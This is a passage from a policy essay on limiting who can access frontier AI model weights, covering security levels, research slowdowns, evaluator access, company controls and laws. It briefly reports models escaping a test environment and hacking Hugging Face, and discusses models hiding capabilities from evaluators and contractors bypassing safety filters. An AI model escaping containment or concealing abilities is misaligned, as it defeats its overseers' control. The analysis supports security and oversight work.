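Nevo reported that some of the AI company employees his team interviewed complained about being limited to predefined code. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture, and they gave very different estimates of what those measures would cost. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees who described a lax approach to security at leading AI companies, which they put down to a desire not to slow progress. These accounts show that people in the industry believe restricted access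 slows research, but not whether the slowdown is 1 percent or 30 percent.

City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI has tried "information tenting", under which only people formally admitted to a project may discuss it, and that this frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. An employee quoted by the industry site Design & Reuse called the arrangement "very tight" and said that "you either had everything or nothing". These accounts are secondhand, and they concern secrecy about ideas, whereas a researcher who uses a model through an interface can still talk to anyone about it.

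The same difference limits what AI companies can learn from the Manhattan Project. The US Army kept many of the people who built the first atomic bomb from knowing about each other's work. In his 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled a group of young technicians who ran calculations on punch-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for. They had finished three problems in nine months. After the laboratory's director got permission to tell them the purpose, they finished nine in three months and invented better methods. Feynman told the story decades later, and he had also taken charge of the group and changed how it worked, so the ninefold improvement can't all be due to the end of secrecy. The story is still a good reason not to hide the purpose of the work, but companies can restrict access to weights without hiding it.

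A two-week pause at OpenAI gives a rough idea of how much tighter security can delay research. The company paused some aspects of training after its models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems and had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Two weeks is 3.8 percent of a year, almost the same as the loss in the worked example. But OpenAI was responding to an emergency and stopped only part of its work, so the pause is weak evidence of how much permanent restrictions would slow a company that had time to plan them.

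Companies could measure fairly easily how much restricted access slows research. 200 researchers making three requests a week produce 600 data points every week, whereas companies may need decades to learn how often insiders steal weights. A company could move half of its teams to the new interface a few months before the others and compare how long each half takes to get from an idea to a finished experiment. It would have to choose the teams at random, because volunteers are likely to be those whose work suits the interface. It would also have to count how many experiments people try, because comparing times would miss the hunches that researchers abandon before testing them.

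### Safety research and outside evaluators

Applying the same limits on weight access to everyone affects some teams much more than others. Teams that make a model more capable by training it on new data can do much of their work through a training interface, but teams studying why it deceives users or whether it is hiding something often need to examine its internals. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which sets out the benefits of publishing weights, says that some interpretability and alignment research needs direct access to a model's parameters, which ordinary programming interfaces don't provide. (Alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers intend.) A company that restricts access to the weights before building a substitute could therefore slow its safety research more than the capability work that creates the danger.

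Safety researchers can use published models instead of the company's own, but those may behave differently. The company can also reserve some of the 50 places in RAND's closed room for safety researchers. If performance engineers take most of the 50, few will be left for interpretability. Management has to decide who gets in, because the cap only limits the number of people.

Outside evaluators have less access to begin with. The most detailed account of their situation comes from Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the British defense think tank RUSI. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, and had support from Google. The study uses three levels of access:

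- AL1, or black-box access, lets evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, with only basic documentation.
- AL2, or gray-box access, adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, and may allow fine-tuning.
- AL3, or white-box access, gives evaluators the weights, the numbers inside the model as it runs, its gradients, its training data and the developer's full documentation.

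With only AL1, evaluators can try a limited number of inputs, which they choose based on their own assumptions about what might go wrong. Hurel and colleagues also cite an argument by Stephen Casper and others that such tests can lead evaluators to mistake the cause of a model's behavior. A model that refuses to help with a dangerous task in a thousand tests may be unable to do the task, or it may have learned to refuse requests worded like those in the tests. Fine-tuning it to stop refusing would help show which is true, but that requires at least AL2.

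The RUSI study concludes that restricted access can prevent evaluators from finding risks and that companies still decide case by case how much access to allow. Some developers give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. Nobody has counted the risks that evaluators missed as a result. Counting them would be hard, because a company would have to give a second group deeper access and see what else that group found.

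The companies' caution has some basis. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as high when evaluators can read a model's internals and medium when they can only send questions, though they call these ratings indicative. But they reject a blanket restriction and recommend controls that would make deeper access safer, such as secure enclaves, environments that data can't leave, session logs and credentials that expire automatically. RAND proposes much the same controls for employees.

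The conflict is therefore smaller than it looks. Most of what AL3 gives evaluators is information about the model, which they can study in a closed room or on a server with an output limit, without taking the weights away. A company that has built such a system for its own staff could let evaluators use it too. A company that instead trusts its employees to load the weight files has no such system to offer outsiders, so it may well refuse them access.

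Giving evaluators deeper access takes work. OpenAI says its staff had to do custom work to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and to versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails. The institute tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to the RUSI study. Developers will probably give such access less often if they have to make special arrangements each time than if evaluators can log in to a standard system.

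Evaluators also have problems unrelated to the weights. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, so they can't run large evaluations before the release. A company could fix this by giving testers more time and computing power, without relaxing its security.

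### Can a good interface save time?

Nevo thought that about 50 approved functions, with an output limit on everything else, could leave researchers a lot of flexibility if the company built good infrastructure for it.

A shared service might even make researchers faster than before. Without one, each of them has to find free chips, load the model, and deal with hardware failures and incompatible software. If this takes two hours a week, a service that does it for them saves 200 researchers 400 hours, more than the 300 they lost to approvals in the example. New employees could start on their first day. A central record of every experiment would also make it easier to repeat one that a colleague ran six months ago.

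The use of services such as Tinker and NNsight somewhat supports this, but their users chose them, and many had no other way to run a very large model. Researchers at a frontier company already have chips and engineers to help them, so they have less to gain from such services. The demonstrations also don't show how long a whole project takes, including failed attempts.

The argument seems convincing for fine-tuning, where most people want the same few operations, and much weaker for debugging. Its strength also depends on whether a company builds the interface before removing access to the files. If it does and people like the interface, many will voluntarily stop using the files, and removing their access will do little to slow research. If it removes access first, researchers will spend months with neither the files nor a good replacement.

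### When AI agents run the experiments

AI agents could take over much of the work of writing and running experiments, which would make restricted access slow research less in some ways and more in others. Working in a windowless room doesn't affect an agent. If a security team rejects an agent's code, the agent can rewrite it in minutes, and it can work on many other experiments while it waits. Agents can also help rebuild old tools to fit a new interface, which should greatly reduce the ten engineers' six months of work.

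Human approval becomes a bottleneck when researchers direct many AI agents. If 200 researchers each direct 50 agents, and each agent makes three requests a week, the security team has 30,000 requests to review every week. At ten minutes each, that would take 125 full-time reviewers. A company with this many requests needs an interface that can decide almost all of them automatically.

Any remaining delay also matters more as the rest of the work speeds up. Suppose an experiment takes five days of work and one day of waiting for approval. The wait makes the experiment 20% longer. If agents reduce the work to half a day, the experiment takes a day and a half, which is three times as long as it would take without the wait.

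Even so, the company would finish the experiment four times faster than before it had agents. The think tank IFP similarly says that automated AI research, even if deliberately paced, might still improve AI much faster than people do today. Whether a company can accept such a pace depends largely on its competitors. Mitch and colleagues observe that companies have less reason to invest in security if they think their rivals aren't. A threefold difference in speed would be much harder to accept than the 3.75 percent in the first example.

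The SL5 draft is written mainly for a company that is close to fully automating its research. The draft expects a model's value at that point to come more from doing research inside the company than from serving customers. This makes delays more harmful, but it also makes the weights more valuable to a thief, who could use the model to automate their own research. Because the draft keeps agents' experiments outside the weight enclaves, an agent could design a new training method and test it on a small model at full speed. It would have to wait only when an experiment needs direct access to the protected weights.

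The task force behind the draft doesn't expect companies to accept all these restrictions now. It wants them to prepare the buildings and hardware early enough that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Until then, researchers could keep working more freely, but the company would have to recognize the need for SL5 at least six months before a capable state tried to steal the model.

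## What have AI companies done, and what do laws require?

Several AI companies restrict access to their weights in ways that resemble RAND's proposal, but none of the leading ones appears to have published how many people have access or how many copies exist. Anthropic has described its controls in the most detail.

### Anthropic's approval system

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It used these protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and doesn't exactly match RAND's SL3.

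According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who wants access to the weights must confirm their identity with a physical security key, give a reason and have a second person approve that particular request. Permission expires automatically, though Anthropic doesn't say after how long.

The rule was part of a non-binding plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page. Anthropic planned to end persistent, high-privilege access to the weights and to give researchers convenient tools that don't expose the weights. The 2025 account describes the approval system but doesn't mention the tools, so outsiders can't tell how much of Anthropic's research goes through narrow interfaces like those RAND proposes.

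In 2025, Anthropic said little about copies beyond listing "restricted storage locations" among its cloud security measures. In its February 2026 risk report, it added that technical controls prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Systems also reject requests from unapproved networks, even if the credentials are valid. These controls should prevent many of the stray copies that RAND worries about, but Anthropic doesn't say in the report how many authorized copies or locations remain.

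Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" in 2025. It hoped to lower them until an intruder would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. Introducing the limits had already forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. The 2026 report claims only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to notice. Neither document gives the rate at which data can leave, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

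In the 2025 account, Anthropic also says that it was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Any bypass of the approval rule would let someone act without the required approval.

### Which insiders are covered?

ASL-3 is meant to protect the weights from criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, but not from "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic counts insiders as sophisticated if they have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, and as basic otherwise.

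The names are misleading because an employee who may request access counts as sophisticated regardless of skill. A talented hacker in the sales department who can't request access counts as basic.

Until May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On that day, Anthropic changed a footnote to broaden the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It activated ASL-3 later that month.

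The people ASL-3 is not designed to stop are largely the same people whose number RAND would cap. Anthropic does have controls against them, since anyone who requests the weights needs approval, but it doesn't claim that those controls are good enough. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop an insider with modest resources even if they have access. Under Anthropic's definition, cutting the access list has a second benefit, because everyone removed from it joins the group that ASL-3 is designed to stop. The size of the excluded group depends on who may submit a request, which Anthropic has not published.

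The February 2026 report keeps the exclusion and says that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take more investment in security than Anthropic has made so far. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, though the details may change. It also recommends that once AI can automate AI research, developers be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use that AI to help cause a catastrophe. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

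At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behavior by employees and AI systems. This would help catch malicious insiders, but the policy doesn't set a target for reducing the number of people with access to model weights.

### Could Anthropic's cloud partners take the weights?

In November 2025 a critic argued on an internet forum that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, in which it promised protection against corporate espionage teams. But Anthropic serves Claude from data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and at least two of these companies compete with it.

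The argument had three steps. First, the range of cloud regions where customers can use Claude suggests that the weights are in many ordinary data centers rather than only a few specially protected ones. Second, an executive at a cloud company who wanted the weights could give a team physical access to the machines, for example by having staff alter entry logs or redirect a new copy to a different server. Third, a competent team with unlimited physical access could probably read the weights from a running machine. Anthropic had published a paper on the hardware protections needed to prevent this, and most data centers don't have them.

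The critic thought such a theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth the risk in the next year at about 6 percent. He didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, but he objected that Anthropic had promised more in its policy than it could deliver.

Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that the ASL-3 protections apply in every environment where the company deploys its models, with no exceptions for cloud partners. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. The 2025 account says that partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval of access.

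A second reply from Anthropic's side said that the policy didn't cover the scenario, because the May 2025 change excluded sophisticated insiders, who could include people at other companies. The critic objected that almost everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people. He estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 if it included everyone with physical or digital access to the machines.

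The difference is large. With an illustrative 0.1 percent yearly chance that any one person fails, the chance of at least one failure is between 5 and 10 percent for the smaller group and between 86 and 95 percent for the larger one. (This exaggerates the danger from the larger group, since a technician who can touch a server still has to get the weights out of it.)

The second employee then clarified that he had meant only people with *authorized* access to the weights, and he didn't believe the partners had thousands of them. Other cloud staff were therefore covered by the promise, and he had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he didn't know all the details. He wasn't sure why the footnote referred to access to "systems that process model weights" instead of the weights themselves.

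That clarification narrowed the exclusion but did not refute the critic's main argument, because an executive might send a technician who lacks authorized access. Another participant pointed out that Amazon's servers have no administrator login that gives access to customers' data and that an outside security firm had checked this design. The critic answered that such designs are much weaker against someone who can tamper with the hardware. There is some support for his answer in Jain and colleagues' description of unencrypted weights in accelerator memory.

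The critic was clearly right that the policy was ambiguous. Whether Anthropic had broken it depends on details of its partners' security that neither side could publish. The February 2026 report doesn't settle the matter, because it uses the same definition of sophisticated insiders. It also lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so at least three outside companies are involved in serving it.

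### What changed at Anthropic in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security. Its Mythos models had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and it was using more AI agents internally than its access controls were built for. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reduced the number of "human and automated accounts with standing access" to systems that contain weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

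This is the clearest public report of a leading developer doing what RAND recommends, and the reduction covers automated accounts, which RAND's caps leave out. But Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts had access before or after, so the reduction could be large or small. The announcement also shows that some accounts still had standing access a year after Anthropic described permissions that expire. The two statements may be compatible, since an account can have access to a system without permission to read the weights on it, and programs that serve a model can't request approval each time.

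For this effort, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also changed roles temporarily, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. Cutting access was one of many tasks, so these figures don't measure the work it required.

An incident from the same period shows that an interface can protect a model's weights without preventing misuse. In April an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at companies that label data for it had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route had been open for several weeks, and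 Anthropic closed it the day it found out. Nobody took any weights. If the contractors had been working with the weight files themselves, Anthropic could have permanently lost control of the model. But for about two weeks they could use a powerful model without the filters that block dangerous biology requests, and limiting access to its weights would not have prevented this.

Restricting who may *use* a model doesn't reduce the number of copies either. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited customers because of its hacking abilities, and sells Fable 5 to the public with broader filters. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, points out that the two models have identical weights. Every machine that serves Fable 5 therefore holds the weights of Mythos 5, and a thief who copied them would get the model without the filters.

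In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said he could extend it if progress was unsatisfactory, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

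The quoted passage doesn't say whether the improvements include fewer people, fewer copies or new interfaces. RAND thought most of its urgent measures would take a company about a year. Six weeks is therefore probably enough to finish work already under way, but not to rebuild the tools researchers use. Even so, the delay shows that a leading developer will give up some of its lead for better security.

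### Other developers

Before Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI described a similar approval system in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024). Under that system, several people must approve access to storage containing sensitive weights, and permissions can expire. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI set out their positions in safety frameworks that they published or revised in 2025. Companies often revise such documents, so their current practice may be stricter or looser.

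| Developer | Who may reach the weights | Where the weights may be, and what may leave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | People whose access several others have approved | Storage shielded from the internet; outgoing traffic only to listed addresses |
| Google DeepMind | Set by reference to RAND's levels | Set by reference to RAND's levels |
| Meta | A core research team for high-risk models; a small number of experts for critical-risk ones | Protection against hacking and theft, without details |
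| Microsoft | Mainly core research, safety and security teams, for the most capable models | Encrypted storage; physical output limits likely for critical-risk models |
| xAI | Not specified | Security sufficient to stop a motivated thief without a state's backing |

None of these documents gives a maximum number of people or copies. Meta's comes closest to limiting the number of people, but "a small number of experts" could mean ten or a hundred, and the limit applies only to models that Meta would stop developing because of the danger.

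Google DeepMind's position is the most interesting because it could imply numerical caps. Its first framework, from May 2024, set out increasingly strict restrictions on access to raw weights. One step stopped people outside the core research team from accessing the weights on their own authority, and a higher step extended this to the core team. In 2025 the company replaced these steps with RAND's levels, recommending SL2 for models with certain dangerous biological or cyber abilities and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Full compliance with SL3 or above would require the caps of 100, 50 and 20. But Google DeepMind promises only security "generally aligned" with a level, which leaves it free to skip the caps.

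China's leading developers are harder to compare because many of them publish the weights of their best models. DeepSeek, for example, released the weights of V3 and R1 for anyone to download. A company that publishes a model's weights has a reason to guard them only before release.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent review of the rewritten policy Anthropic introduced in February 2026, reports that twelve companies, including Anthropic, have adopted safety frameworks of this kind. The rewrite separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for everyone. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The dispute over cloud partners supports the first point, because Anthropic had made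 a specific promise about corporate spies and then struggled to explain whom it covered. A vaguer promise would have avoided the argument, but the critic would have had nothing to check.

### What laws and codes require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to RAND's proposal. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and companies can follow the voluntary code to show that they comply. For unreleased weights, the code asks a company to:

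- keep a secure internal register of all devices and locations where it stores them
- authorize only the people and software that need access, and audit this at least every six months
- have its security team review software that can reach the weights, and harden it, for instance by limiting output
- limit the number of people who can reach the weights through interfaces that it has not hardened

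The last item is the same reduction in access that RAND recommends, but without specific numbers. A company may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same goal.

The code's overall goal includes protection against insiders, with no exception for those who have access to the weights. Anthropic has signed the code, and it is unclear how that fits with the exclusion in ASL-3. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have also signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these measures, and Meta refused to sign.

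American state laws mostly require companies to disclose their practices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't prescribe specific measures, so a company could comply without limiting how many people can access the weights.

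Once a company has published its framework, however, it has to follow it, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. This gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that wrote "no more than 50 people can read the weights" would risk a fine when it added a fifty-first person, a risk it could mostly avoid by writing "appropriate access controls" instead. The law also lets companies remove details from the published version to protect their security.

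SB 53 requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A company might therefore never have to report that a state had secretly copied a model for its own research. The EU code is stricter and asks companies to report serious breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of them.

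New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it shortens the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' article *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028, and how much they reveal about access to weights will depend on what companies promise, because an auditor can hardly fault a company that set no limits.

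Anthropic also wants federal rules. Its earlier proposal included security requirements for weights and infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive calls for legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators placed inside companies, and limits on the pace of development. No federal law yet limits how many people or places may hold a model's weights.

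### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can check where a model's weights are stored more easily than they can check who has access to them. Cloud companies publish the regions where customers can use a model, which gives a minimum for the number of places that hold its weights. This minimum is rough because a region can send requests to machines elsewhere. There is no comparable public evidence of who can access the weights or of copies used in research.

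Security certificates help a little. Anthropic holds several, including SOC 2 Type 2, which requires an independent auditor to test whether a company's controls worked as described over a period of months. An auditor could confirm that employees need a second person's approval, but the certificate doesn't limit how many people may ask for it. Outside auditors also reviewed Anthropic's early design for ASL-3 and suggested important improvements, but the company has not published them in detail.

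Anthropic's risk reports are more informative, but the company removes sensitive passages from the public versions. In February 2026, for example, it removed a footnote on the approval system. Under the July policy, outside reviewers would see almost everything and publish their opinion, including whether the removals were justified. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy requires such a review only if a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The company's independent trustees can also request one. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the weights are secure.

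In October 2026, Anthropic gave researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the same access to its internal systems as employees (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). This was the start of the most direct form of verification. An evaluator inside the company could in principle count the accounts with access to the weights and compare the total with the company's claims. But METR's task is to review safety, and nothing public suggests that it has made such a count.

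Companies have a fair reason to keep their access lists and storage locations secret, but the number of people with access or of copies is much less sensitive. A spy who learns that 40 people can copy a model still doesn't know who they are, and an auditor could confirm that number without revealing the names.
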